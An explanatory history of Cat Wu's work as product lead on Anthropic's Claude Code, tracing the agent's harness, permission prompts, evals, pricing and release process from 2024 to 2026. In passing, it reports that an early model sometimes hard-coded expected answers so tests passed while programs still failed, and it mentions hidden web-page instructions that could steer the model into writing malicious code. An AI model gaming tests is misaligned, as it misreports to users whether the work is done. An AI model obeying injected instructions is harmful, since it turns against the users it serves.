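# Cat Wu's Tenure as Product Lead of Anthropic's Claude Code, 2024 to 2026

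## Claude Code and Cat Wu's job on it

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic, the American company that trains the Claude AI models. It uses a language model to read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until a task is done. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a program for the terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and later brought it to the desktop, the web and mobile phones. The engineer Boris Cherny wrote the first prototype. Cat Wu was its product manager, the person who works out with engineers what a product should do and for whom, and prepares it for release. She later became head of product for Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for non-coding office work, and announced her departure in November 2026.

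It is hard to say how much credit Wu deserves for how Claude Code developed, because several people built it from the start and a different group at Anthropic trains its model. Following one small repair from beginning to end makes it easier to see which part of the work her team did.

### One bug fix, step by step

In its documentation, Anthropic explains the agent using a developer's request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in the file behaves as it should, and in this example three of them fail.

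Along with the user's request, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far, a list of tools it may call, and a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a product gives the model before the request. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a paper with an appendix on the design that Claude Code shares with its rivals, lists what a system prompt usually contains: an identity for the agent, memory from earlier sessions, advice on using each tool, facts about the machine, rules of conduct and specialised skills. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, counts 12 to 15 named sections in Claude Code's system prompt. Claude Code stores the identity, rules and tool descriptions for reuse because they stay fixed, and it rebuilds the rest at every turn.

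The model's first response is a request to run the command `npm test`. A model on its own can only produce text, so Claude Code runs the command and returns the output, which lists the three failures. The model's second response is a request to read auth.ts and its test file. If the developer had typed only "fix the failing tests", the model would have searched for the relevant source files before reading them. On the third turn the model edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth response reports the fix in one sentence and calls no tool, so the loop ends. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. A larger job, such as reorganising the login code and updating its tests, can chain dozens of tool calls.

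The developer may have to answer permission prompts, which are requests to approve an action before the agent takes it. In the Manual setting, Claude Code asks before editing files or running shell commands (commands typed into the terminal), so even this fix could raise three prompts, one for each test run and one for the edit. Reading files inside the project raises none. A developer who trusts `npm test` can approve it in advance. According to Anthropic, when the user refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

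Claude Code also copies each file before changing it, so the user can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems, where the user has to rely on permissions.

In the first months, these prompts took up much of a user's attention. Wu told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that at launch she read every one carefully and often refused, asking whether the model had checked particular files. Current versions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

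Everything in the example except the model belongs to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes a test with four conditions: an action loop, tools for files and the shell, management of the model's context, and guardrails that work while the agent runs. Claude Code meets all four, and so does Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. Context management is the hardest of the four to notice in a short fix. A model can take in only so much text at once, and file contents and command outputs fill the space quickly. As the limit approaches, Claude Code replaces the older conversation with a summary. The summary can omit detailed instructions from early in the session, so Anthropic tells users to keep lasting rules in a file named CLAUDE.md.

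Wu's team built the harness, while Anthropic's researchers trained the model. The division between the two changes over time. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from May 2025, Cherny said Anthropic could put a new ability in the model itself, in Claude Code, or in an outside program that calls Claude Code. Anthropic put the summarising of long conversations in Claude Code because the model could not yet rewrite its own memory and Cherny did not want users to need an extra tool for it. The team tried several methods, including cutting old messages, and settled on asking the model for a summary, so this part of the harness works only as well as the model summarises. A user whose bug takes four turns to fix this month, when it took ten last month, can't tell whether the harness or the model improved.

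Anthropic's staff can tell somewhat better, because they have evals. An eval is a repeatable test that scores a model or product on a fixed set of tasks. If they change only the system prompt, the difference in score comes from the harness, and if they change only the model, it comes from the model. Wu told Willison that her team started with capability evals, which test whether Claude fixes a bug and passes the tests when given a complete description of the task and the full codebase. The team then added evals for behaviour that annoyed users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to go on, or telling the user it was time to sleep. When asked whether she could be sure that a change to the system prompt had improved the product, Wu said the team did not have complete confidence.

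After the tests pass, the repaired file is still on one developer's machine. To get it into the product, the developer submits a pull request, a proposed code change that others review before it joins the main codebase. The Claude Code team uses pull requests for its own code. In October 2025, according to Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), Claude reviewed each pull request at Anthropic first, and a human approved the final merge. By July 2026 the team had begun to let Claude review changes to the product's outer layers without a human. It kept manual review for the most critical parts, including the system prompt, which could be changed only with a designated owner's approval.

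### Wu's career and titles

Wu studied computer science at Princeton from 2013 to 2017 and then spent a year at YouTube, according to *刚刚，Claude Code产品一姐加入OpenAI*, Wang Han's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. AI Engineer's *Cat Wu*, a profile from a conference where she spoke, gives dates for her later jobs. She was a product engineer at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, from 2018 to 2020. In 2020 and 2021 she was an engineering manager at the data-software company Dagster Labs, where she led the creation of its first commercial product. From October 2021 to August 2024 she was a partner at the venture capital firm Index Ventures, where she also built software tools that scanned X for new companies and spotted open-source projects gaining momentum. Index Ventures' own page, *Cat Wu*, lists the same degree and employers and adds time at JPMorgan, but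 gives no dates.

Wu joined Anthropic in August 2024 as a product manager on the research side, where her job was to connect model research to what customers needed. Cherny arrived in September, according to Casey Newton, who interviewed him for the newsletter Platformer. Neither started out on a coding product. Cherny's tool spread inside the company that autumn. According to AI Engineer, Wu used it to build small applications that analysed user feedback, run evals to see which benchmarks Anthropic should trust, and make practice environments for training models, all without writing the code by hand. She also sent Cherny a lot of feedback. His team was looking for a product manager at the time, and he told Latent Space that he went to the manager and asked for her by name.

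Later sources describe her role inconsistently. Latent Space introduced her in May 2025 as the product manager for Claude Code. That summer she left for Cursor, a start-up with a competing coding tool, and returned within weeks, according to reporting by The Information that Wang cites. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), a September article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, called her the "founding product manager" and used "engineer" only for Cherny and Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer on the project. A month later Every called Wu and Cherny "the founding engineers of Claude Code" and its creators. That label is wrong for Wu, or at least generous. She said in the Latent Space interview that the original team was Cherny, Bidasaria and a colleague named Ben, and that she joined once researchers across the company had started to depend on the tool.

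By 19 March 2026, Wu was "Head of Product for Claude Code", according to *Anthropic PM Reveals How AI Tools Are Reshaping Product Development Cycles* (Hiller, 2026), a short news item that is thin support for anything beyond the date. In April, the page for her interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* (Lenny's Newsletter), gave her a job title that also covered Cowork. AI Engineer lists her as head of product for Claude Code and "product lead" for Cowork. She was probably promoted between September 2025 and March 2026, though a journalist's phrase such as "founding product manager" may describe someone's history rather than their current post.

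### How Wu and Cherny divided the work

Most of the evidence on Wu's role comes from Wu, her colleagues and Anthropic. The interviewers were friendly, and several had ties to the subject. The publication Every advertised its own Claude Code course at the top of its article. Rachitsky discloses on his page that he may be an investor in companies he discusses. A Latent Space host greeted Wu as a friend, and Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

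The interviews are still good evidence of how Wu and Cherny described their jobs at a given date, and both were present for two of them, so each could correct the other. But they don't reliably show who made a particular decision, or what another product manager would have done in Wu's place. People promoting a product together have little reason to discuss their disagreements in public. Outsiders can inspect the software, and *Harness Engineering* describes three layers of permission checks in Claude Code in some detail, but nobody can tell from source code whose idea each layer was.

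Wu gave her earliest and most modest account of the job in May 2025, when she told Latent Space that she managed the product "with a pretty light touch". She said that Cherny and the engineers were strong product thinkers, and that most features came from people building what they wished the tool had, with very little coming from the top. She cleared obstacles and made sure features were ready on the legal and marketing sides. The whole team made the longer-term plan, trying to guess what models would do well three months ahead.

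Web fetching, a feature from that spring, is one example of what clearing obstacles involved. Users had asked for Claude Code to fetch web pages, and Wu said the team worked closely with Anthropic's lawyers on a version that companies could feel safe with. In that version, the agent could open only addresses the user had supplied, in a message or in CLAUDE.md, and addresses mentioned on a page it had already fetched. Wu did not say who proposed this rule.

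In the October 2025 interview with Every, Dan Shipper asked Wu and Cherny how they split responsibility. Wu said that Cherny set the technical direction and had been the product visionary for many of the features. She described her own role as a supporting one, which included making sure that pricing and packaging (which features come with which subscription) suited users. She also took features through the launch process: deciding which prototypes Anthropic's employees should try, setting the quality those prototypes had to reach first, and explaining the finished features to customers. She said the newer work of bringing Claude Code to more places started instead with customer conversations, which engineers were brought into.

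Whoever chooses the prototypes that go to employees, and sets the bar they must clear, has considerable say in what the product becomes, even in a supporting role and even if every idea comes from an engineer. Cherny immediately objected to Wu's description, calling her humble and saying she had a really big role in the product's direction. He added that direction came from everyone on the team. For example, Bidasaria had built to-do lists and subagents (extra copies of the agent that take on part of a task), and two other colleagues had built hooks and plugins. He praised Wu's role in general terms but credited other people with every feature he named. Compliments between colleagues on a podcast prove little, but the named features are a useful check on later accounts. Wang, for instance, credits Wu and the team with setting the product's roadmap and its overall framework of features from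 2025, which is more than Wu claimed for herself that year.

Wu's account was more confident in April 2026, on the episode of Lenny's Podcast that Rachitsky's page covers and StationLM (2026) transcribed. Rachitsky opened by saying that people did not give her enough credit. She replied that Cherny was the tech lead and "very much the product visionary", good at saying what the product should be in three to six months. She said a lot of her own role was finding the path from the present product to that vision. She also spent more of her time than he did getting marketing, sales, finance and the people who manage computing capacity to agree on the plan, and removing whatever blocked a finished feature from shipping.

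Wu said the two of them were about 80 percent in agreement. She described another 20 percent that she cared about more and drove herself, and a further 20 percent that he cared about more and drove. These figures add up to 120, so they aren't meant literally. She gave no examples from her own 20 percent, which would have shown the most about her influence.

Cherny's role hardly changes between the first interview and the third, but Wu's expands from removing obstacles to other people's features to being responsible for how the current product develops into a later one. She also deals with more departments. Her job probably did grow, because by 2026 she had a second product and a more senior title, but she may also have become less inclined to play it down. It is not possible to distinguish between these explanations from the interviews alone.

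Wu told Rachitsky that a product manager on a tool as general as Claude Code must first narrow down whom a feature serves and which problem it solves. She gave the example of permission prompts. If the users are professional developers at large companies, and constant prompts wear them out, the goal is to get those developers safely to zero prompts, which rules out many other ways of reducing prompts. The team reviewed its metrics together every week. It also kept a written list of principles, including who the key users were and why, so that engineers could settle trade-offs without waiting for a product manager. Wu's group wrote one-page briefs for ambiguous features and saved full specifications for a few projects, mostly heavy infrastructure that took months.

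Wu estimated that Anthropic had perhaps 30 or 40 product managers that April, and her group was responsible only for the core of Claude Code and Cowork. A separate enterprise group handled cost and security controls for large customers of both products, and a growth group worked with hers on winning users. Another group ran the developer platform that Claude Code depends on. Dianne Penn's research group gathered customers' complaints about the models and took them to the researchers. In *Anthropic’s first technical PM on token maxing, the jagged edge*, Lenny's Newsletter also credits Penn with helping to incubate Claude Code.

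## From internal tool to public product, August 2024 to July 2025

Anthropic's staff had been trying to make Claude write software for about three years before Wu and Cherny arrived. The fullest account of that work is *The making of Claude Code*, an oral history that Anthropic presents on its *Features* page as the inside story of the product. The Chinese outlet Zimubang retold it at length in *亲历者讲述* (2026). A company's history of its own successful product will favour the decisions that worked, though the speakers in Anthropic's account admit to many bugs and false starts.

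The researcher Dawn Drain joined Anthropic in 2021 and spent her first three years trying to produce a model that could program as well as she could. In 2022 the company built a coding assistant as a plug-in for the editor VS Code. It offered several suggestions when users asked about a problem, but it couldn't search their files or run their tests. Over the next year the researchers gave their models a command line and search tools. Drain also spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, line-by-line records of what a change removes and adds.

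This work produced clide, an internal command-line tool that started slowly and needed long commands that colleagues compared to spells. Drain once used it to ask a question about a folder far too big for the model to read at once. Clide sent the job to a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and collected their answers. Cherny learned of clide soon after he joined in September 2024, when he wrote a pull request by hand and his colleague Adam Wolff told him he should have used clide. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem and clide wrote the whole change, five to ten lines of it. Anthropic therefore had a coding agent in a terminal before Cherny wrote his, and well before Wu had any part in one, but it was too awkward for most people to use.

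### Claude CLI spreads inside the company

Cherny worked in Labs, a team that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann had started in January 2024 because no coding agent on the market could yet do real work. According to Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026), the write-up of a talk Cherny gave at the Paris start-up campus, he was told to prototype what might come next. The team was also supposed to find products whose use would show researchers how to improve the models. Cherny first planned a small code-checking tool, but Mann told him to try something bigger.

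He began by learning to use Anthropic's API, which lets outside programs send requests to Claude, and had a demo in about two days. He called it Claude CLI, for "command-line interface". Nobody had asked him for a terminal program, according to *Inside Claude Code*, a written summary of an interview he later gave to the start-up investor Y Combinator. The first tool he gave the model was bash, which runs commands typed into a terminal, and he copied the code for it from Anthropic's documentation. At first he used the program for odd requests. For example, when he asked what music he was listening to, it took a screenshot of Apple Music and read the title. He started using it every day only after he let it work on code.

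Cherny posted the demo to the company's Slack and got two or three likes. The next day he saw a colleague, Robert Boyce, in the office using Claude CLI to write code. Cherny started working weekends. By October he was on the project almost full time, and every week he asked Raphael Lee, who ran engineering in Labs, for more people. Wolff, who became the team's first manager, wanted to keep it small because he expected a bigger group to over-design the product and hold too many meetings. Cherny later agreed that the team's small size had helped.

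Mann gave the project a little of his time. Bidasaria also joined it, but sources disagree on when he arrived. He joined Labs in August 2024 according to Zimubang, but joined Anthropic in November according to *How Claude Code is built*.

Cherny opened the tool to his immediate colleagues first and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. About 20 percent of the engineering team used it on the first day and 50 percent by the fifth, according to *How Claude Code is built*. Cherny told Latent Space that the chart of daily users went straight up for days. He recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

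These figures are impressive for an internal tool, but they are little evidence of what outside developers would pay for. Anthropic's employees used it for free, knew how the model tended to behave, and could complain to the person who wrote the tool. Some employees still found it too weak. Tristan Hume, a performance engineer, worked on code for specialised chips that had no public documentation, and he could give early versions only a narrow range of tasks.

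Wu was one of the heaviest early users of Claude CLI. She used it to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Somebody has to write the task, its supporting files and the check. Wu spent tens of hours giving Claude CLI instructions until it had built a working environment, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮* (2026), an article by Zimubang that draws on the oral history. The experience convinced her that the tool was useful, but it needed a lot of steering, even from someone who had worked as an engineer and could tell when the output was wrong.

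Cherny replied quickly to Wu's long feedback messages, often to say that he had already built the feature or fixed the bug. He eventually asked if she wanted to join the project. In the Latent Space interview, neither of them named a feature that came from her feedback, so her influence on the prototype is hard to gauge. Other colleagues, including Boyce, were also using the prototype.

### The decision to launch

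The project was approved in December 2024. Six or seven people from Labs and other teams then spent a two-week sprint building the login process and a way for users to report problems. They reviewed one another's code very lightly. Cherny had already made the tool update automatically and collect usage data, so a colleague who complained about something could get a fix within minutes.

The team was also using Claude Code to write Claude Code, an example of dogfooding, or using one's own product at work before selling it. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 conference talk, Wolff later made a general argument from this practice. He said that once code takes almost no effort to write, a team's one remaining advantage is how fast it learns, including how fast it removes features that turn out badly.

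*How Claude Code is built* reports that some people at Anthropic doubted whether to release the tool at all. Foxxe Labs, a small website and a weak source, quotes Cherny as saying the team thought it "could be our secret sauce". If it made Anthropic's engineers faster, a release would make competitors' engineers faster too. But in the Latent Space interview, Cherny said that nothing in Claude Code's source was secret and that the secret sauce was all in the model. On that view, Anthropic would have protected very little by keeping the tool to itself. He also said that one reason to release it was to learn how people use agents. Coding was a natural place to start because people were already using agents there.

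Outside testers were lukewarm before launch. Wu later recalled that many of them thought the idea was cool but found the product full of bugs. The team kept to its schedule anyway. Neither Zimubang nor TMTPost says who made that decision, so it can't be credited to Wu. It was probably less daring than it sounds, because Anthropic released the tool as a research preview, its label for features released early with no promise that they are finished or permanent, and automatic updates meant that users would not be stuck with the first version for long.

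Around this time, Alex Isken in product marketing named the product. Igor Kofman drew the large text logo with Claude's help, and the designer Meaghan Choi added Clawd, a small cartoon character. At ten o'clock on the night before release, Cherny was still unhappy with how the terminal displayed headings, lists and bold text. He had tried several popular libraries, but each got some of the spacing, wrapping or colours wrong, so he asked Claude to write a replacement. It took one or two prompts, and Anthropic shipped the result.

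Claude Code came out in February 2025 alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything, and he began walking to colleagues' desks to get them to install it. He was soon holding weekly feedback meetings with Cherny and Wu. Jarred Sumner, the founder of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, asked Claude Code to add data compression to one part of Bun and gave it the relevant technical standard. The first attempts were poor, but after several rounds of correction it worked, and Sumner rearranged Bun's priorities to suit the agent. Anthropic's oral history includes both men because they became enthusiasts, and it has far fewer accounts from developers who tried the preview for an afternoon and gave up.

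### Why it ran in a terminal

In early 2025, most developers used AI through their code editor. Cherny told Latent Space that if the team had wanted a product with broad appeal right away, it would have built something like the AI editors Cursor or Windsurf, which he used and thought were awesome. He wanted to build something at an earlier stage that might become a big product in a year as models improved. A terminal program needed little interface work, so the team spent its time elsewhere and gave users what he called raw access to the model.

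It also let users combine Claude Code with other programs. Cherny compared Claude Code to a Unix utility, a small command-line program that does one job and passes its output to the next program. A colleague in finance fed spreadsheet data into it from the command line and asked questions about the figures. A developer with a thousand style violations in a codebase could start a thousand copies, one for each violation.

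Claude Code had a non-interactive mode for this kind of work. The user typed `claude -p` and an instruction, and Claude Code ran without stopping to ask anything. Cherny thought it worked best on jobs that only read files. For jobs that changed files, he advised users to approve a few specific commands in advance, such as `git status`, which lists changed files, rather than bash as a whole. Some companies used the mode on hundreds of thousands of old tests to find which to repair or drop. Wu told users to begin with one test, then try ten, and study the failures before going further.

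The team itself used this mode as a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes. Ordinary linters apply fixed rules, but the team gave Claude a short list of checks in plain English, such as looking for spelling errors and making sure the comments still matched the code. Claude then fixed what it found and added the fixes to the pull request.

The terminal had drawbacks. Terminals differ slightly in how they behave, and the codes that control colour and layout go back to the 1970s. Cherny compared the work to building websites when every browser needed its own fixes. Very little had been written about designing for terminals, so the team worked out much of the visual style itself.

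### Simple tools in place of elaborate ones

The first public version gave the model a few tools for reading and editing files, listing directories, searching files by name or content, and running bash commands. Permission prompts worked much as they do in today's Manual setting, and users could write patterns to allow or block particular commands.

Cherny's main reason for having Claude Code ask before making edits was quality. A user who immediately notices the model going in the wrong direction saves ten minutes of useless work. He also had two safety concerns. Hidden instructions in a web page could lead the model to write malicious code, and a careless bash command could delete everything on the machine. He would have liked to run every command inside a container, a sealed-off environment where mistakes do little damage, but he thought setting one up was too much work for most people.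 Soon after launch, the team added a mode that accepted edits automatically, the first step in a longer move away from permission prompts.

Early versions of Claude Code used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find the right code. In RAG, a program cuts the codebase into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the program converts it to numbers too and gives the model the pieces whose numbers are closest. The team used a ready-made system from Voyage, which worked fairly well.

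They replaced it with ordinary text search, which the model runs itself as many times as necessary. For example, when asked about a login fault, the model might search for "login", read one of the files it finds, and then search for a function named in that file. Cherny said this performed much better and avoided two problems with an index: it goes out of date whenever somebody edits the code, and it has to be stored somewhere, which puts sensitive code at risk if the firm storing it is hacked. However, searching this way takes longer and uses more tokens, the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for.

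When the hosts asked which benchmark showed the difference in performance, Cherny said it was mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks, which is weak evidence for a large claim. The other two reasons hold up without measurement, and a team that wanted companies to trust it with their code might have dropped the index for those reasons alone.

The team also considered databases and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items, for project memory before settling on CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session. A developer can keep one in the project's main folder, others in subfolders and another in the home directory for personal preferences. Claude Code carried over nothing else from one session to the next. Wu advised people who wanted to continue a job the next day to have Claude record the state of the work in a separate document, then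 have it read that document in the next session.

In its first months, Claude Code lacked the separate planning mode of rivals such as Cline and Roo Code, in which the agent proposes changes without making them. Cherny told users to ask for a plan and tell Claude not to write any code yet, and he said it would generally follow that instruction. For difficult redesigns, he asked for three approaches at once, and Claude Code would start three extra agents to research them.

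Cherny based this approach on what he called the bitter lesson, after an argument in AI research that general methods using more computing power eventually outperform hand-built ones. He admitted that before he joined Anthropic he would have favoured knowledge graphs. He now expected better models to take over the functions of whatever developers built around them. Wu described the aim in more practical terms, saying that the harness should pass the user's request to the model in its purest form and not interfere.

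As a result, the team rewrote the code from scratch every three or four weeks, usually to make it simpler, according to Cherny. He said Claude wrote around 80 percent of it, with people reviewing the changes. He called the product "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model". That description is partly salesmanship, since the same interview covers permission rules, automatic summaries, slash commands and a web-fetching feature that required legal work. But the search and memory designs were simpler than the ones they replaced.

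### What it cost

Claude Code had no subscription of its own at first. Users paid for the tokens they consumed, which Wu told Latent Space came to about $6 a day for each active user. The podcast's introduction compared that with Cursor's $20 a month. Wu said Claude Code came out "a bit higher", but at twenty working days a month it cost $120, six times as much. Usage also varied widely, and some Anthropic engineers had used more than $1,000 worth of tokens in a day.

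Wu said pay-as-you-go pricing let people try Claude Code without commitment and suited those who ran it from scripts. Some users had told her they wanted a predictable bill before they would rely on it, and the team had discussed a subscription but had not decided on one. Cost mattered to her partly because an agent that produces fewer tokens is both cheaper and faster to answer.

Cherny thought the tool should be judged by its effect on productivity rather than its price. Engineers are expensive, so a tool that made one 50 or 70 percent more productive would be worth far more than $6 a day. His argument depended on the gain being real, and Anthropic had no measurement of it at the time. Cherny guessed that his own output had doubled, that some colleagues had gained tenfold, and that others, who used the tool for little more than describing their changes, had gained perhaps 10 percent. Wu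 wanted to measure the time from the first saved change to the merged pull request and the number of features that nobody would otherwise have built. She had noticed engineers fixing a customer's bug ten minutes after hearing of it and then saying that they would have left it in the backlog without Claude Code.

### Building for a model that did not exist yet

In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny summed up the team's approach as building for the model six months away. When he wrote the prototype, the current model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could not code well enough to make the product worthwhile. Mann roughly estimated that a team has to tolerate a product that works only 20 or 30 percent of the time at first, but that the next model raises the success rate to about 80 percent and the one after that to more than 90.

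The Latent Space interview is better evidence here than Y Combinator's because Cherny said much the same in it before it was clear whether Claude Code would succeed. Y Combinator's interview came after it had succeeded, and people often describe a success afterwards as if they had planned it. Wu also said much the same in the Latent Space interview, but with a shorter horizon of three months. She listed what she hoped for: finding the right information unaided, finishing every part of a task and using several tools together.

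Claude Code still needed many improvements at launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was very persistent and took instructions too literally. When asked to make a test pass, it might write the expected answer directly into the code, so the test passed but the program still didn't work. Over long jobs, repeated summaries could obscure what the user originally wanted. Cherny also acknowledged in *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic* that early versions made errors and sometimes got stuck in costly loops, and pay-as-you-go users were charged for those loops.

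Anthropic could do more about these faults than a start-up building on another company's model. Wu said most of its researchers used Claude Code every day, so they ran into the failures themselves and could try to correct them in the next round of training. In betting on better models, the product team was partly relying on these colleagues. Some of the team's influence therefore went through the model, where it is almost impossible to trace. A complaint about hard-coded tests might lead to a change in training, and users would see only that Claude had improved.

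In May 2025, Anthropic released its next models, Claude 4, and took Claude Code out of research preview, letting developers use it in their editors and on GitHub. Zimubang treats Claude 4 as the turning point and says product design could do only so much until the model was good enough. Wu had already said something similar when asked why Anthropic was doing so well with developers. She pointed to the model's skill at writing code and called it the only reason Claude Code was possible. She may have been modest, and new features were arriving at the same time as new models. But she had more reason than anyone to credit the product, so her answer is some evidence that the model mattered more.

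### Two weeks at Cursor

Wu and Cherny left Anthropic around the start of July 2025 and, according to the technology publication The Information, joined Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. *Anysphere hires Anthropic's Claude Code leaders amid AI talent race* (2025), an Investing.com summary of the report dated 1 July, lists Cherny as chief architect and head of engineering and Wu as head of product. The move was awkward because Cursor competed with Claude Code while relying on Anthropic's models. It was also surprising because Cherny had explained on a podcast just weeks earlier why he didn't want to build a product like Cursor.

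By 16 July, Cherny and Wu were back at Anthropic. Mascarenhas (2025), in *Sources: Anthropic has rehired Boris Cherny and Cat Wu*, reported their return in The Information, citing unnamed sources, and called it a surprising reversal. The dates, employers and job titles are reliable, but neither report explains why the two left or came back.

Nothing in the reporting shows that Anthropic promised Wu a promotion, offered more money or put pressure on Anysphere. Job titles could have played a part, since head of product was a clear step up from product manager for Wu, and she would get a bigger title at Anthropic within the year. So could Anthropic's strong interest in recovering the two people most associated with its coding product, particularly from a customer that competed with it.

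Later accounts interpret the same few facts in hindsight. In a 2026 profile of Cherny for The Information, Rocket Drew wrote that Cherny had almost left for good and that Claude Code's growth since then vindicated his return. The growth shows that going back turned out well for him, but not what he was thinking in July 2025. TMTPost remarked that Wu and Cherny always seemed to come and go together in those days. They did move together that summer, but that doesn't show whether they decided jointly or one followed the other.

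The absence is also weak evidence of how much the product needed either of them. Two weeks is too short for the loss of a product manager to have noticeable effects, and *How Claude Code is built* reports that the team had around ten engineers by that July. The headline on Mascarenhas's report credited both with developing Claude Code, while Drew's profile less than a year later named only Cherny as the person behind Anthropic's breakthrough hit.

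## How features were chosen and released, August 2025 to April 2026

When Wu and Cherny rejoined the Claude Code team in July 2025, it already had a habit of building something quickly, giving it to colleagues and seeing whether they kept using it. Over the next nine months, the team made this its standard way of releasing features. Wu's fullest descriptions of the process date from March, April and July 2026, but by October 2025 she was already deciding which prototypes Anthropic's employees should try and how good they had to be first, so the team was probably following the main steps by then.

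### From idea to research preview

Anyone on the team could propose a feature. In the interview that StationLM transcribed, Wu told Rachitsky that the team also received tens of thousands of requests from users on GitHub, for "every single thing under the sun". Many of her engineers could see a complaint on X and release something in response by the end of the week, with almost no help from a product manager. Wu told Willison that when Claude Code couldn't do something employees wanted, they changed the product instead of looking for another tool.

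The person with the idea usually built a rough working version with Claude Code, often in an afternoon. Instead of holding short daily stand-up meetings to report progress, the team showed one another demos. *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #100* (panicdev, 2026), a Korean blog post that quotes Wu's writing at length, gives the example of plugins, packages of extra features for Claude Code. A colleague named Noah wrote a specification and gave it to Claude Code. Claude Code produced a prototype that was nearly ready for release, and the team based the final version on it.

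The prototype then went to everyone at Anthropic and to a few early customers, whose feedback Wu wanted to be as brutal as possible. A feature went further only if it reached set levels of active users and retention, the share of people who kept using it after trying it. Wu said every engineer knew these thresholds. She thought they also made features more polished, because colleagues would stop using anything that felt unfinished and the team would then not release it.

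Wu gave no figures for either part of the bar and didn't say how many prototypes failed to meet it. Its main weakness is that it measures use by Anthropic's employees, who were still not typical of outside developers and may keep using a feature that would confuse a newcomer. Counting active users also favours features that people need every day over those that are essential but rarely needed.

Still, the team could learn something from employees' use of a feature when it had no better measure. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code with Wu, introduced AskUserQuestion, a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question during a task. An eval for this tool is hard to write because whether a question is welcome depends partly on the user's taste. The team had few evals at the time, so it relied mostly on colleagues trying the tool at work.

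When a feature was ready, its engineer posted it in the "launch room", a permanent internal channel for releases. The head of documentation, the head of product marketing and two colleagues who worked with outside developers then took over, and could have an announcement ready the next day. This meant engineers didn't have to negotiate each release from scratch. Wu told Rachitsky that setting up this kind of arrangement is a product manager's job, including deciding when engineers should involve other departments and what they can expect from them.

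The team released almost every feature as a research preview. By promising less, it could release features after a week or two of work. It then collected praise in one internal channel and complaints in another, and tried to fix the problems in the next version.

### Faster releases and shorter plans

Wu told Rachitsky that the timelines for many features had fallen from six months to one month, and sometimes to a week or a day. She did not give an average or a list of features with dates, so the one-day releases may have been rare. A traditional team might spend six months on a complete product, whereas the Claude Code team counted a feature as released once it was a research preview, with known faults left for later. Development probably did get faster, since Claude was writing most of the code, but part of the reduction comes from counting features as released at an earlier stage.

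Rachitsky asked whether the team owed its pace to Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic employees could use before the public. Wu said that it had helped a little, but that the team had already been moving fast for several quarters. She gave more credit to the team's very light formal process and the expectation that anyone could get an idea to users in less than a week. Her ranking of these causes is hard to test because the team's process and the models were improving together.

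The team gave up the detailed list of features that product managers used to agree with other departments several quarters ahead, but it still made longer-term plans. Hiller's report that it had abandoned long-term roadmaps entirely is too strong. Cherny described what the product should become over the next three to six months, and Wu had a definite sequence in mind. Claude first had to complete single tasks reliably. Users would then run several at once, and eventually fifty or hundreds, most of them on remote machines because a laptop would run out of memory. Wu thought the hardest skill in her profession was now defining what a product should look like in one month.

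Much of the work that such a list would have included came instead from "side quests", Wu's term for short experiments that people chose for themselves. Claude Code's desktop version, AskUserQuestion and the to-do list all began this way.

### Wu's essay on product management

Anthropic published Wu's essay "Product management on the AI exponential" on 19 March 2026. Its web address now leads to *Product development in the agentic era*, an article by Yan, another Anthropic product manager. The "exponential" in Wu's title refers to the models' growing abilities, and Yan uses the same phrase. *Lessons from Cat Wu*, by Buteau, quotes Wu as saying that "staying on the exponential" was the main thing her team designed for. She meant that they should always expect AI to keep getting better.

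Wu argued that product managers ordinarily gather requirements, fix a plan and spend months carrying it out, assuming that what is technically possible will stay about the same. A team building on language models can't rely on that, because a new model may arrive halfway through the project. "You're building on ground that's rising underneath you," she wrote. The team may spend months working around a weakness that the next model doesn't have, or reject an idea that would work with a model released soon afterwards.

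She therefore advised product managers to plan in short cycles, build a prototype before writing much documentation, and review existing features whenever a new model comes out. She also told them to choose the simplest version that works. While prototyping, she suggested using more tokens than seems necessary and reducing the cost later, when cheaper models can do the same job.

The to-do list shows how this worked. Early users asked Claude Code for changes that affected, say, 20 places in a codebase, but it would change five and stop. Bidasaria asked himself what a person would do and gave Claude a list to work through. The model didn't reliably tick off finished items, so the team added automatic reminders every few messages. The next model kept its list up to date without reminders, so the team removed them. By April 2026, Wu told Rachitsky, the list mainly helped people see what Claude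 was doing.

Wu called the reminders a hack and used them to show why teams should avoid clever workarounds. But they solved a real problem for Claude Code's users at the time. Waiting for a better model would have left those users with a quarter of the job done. The example better supports making workarounds easy to remove than avoiding them altogether.

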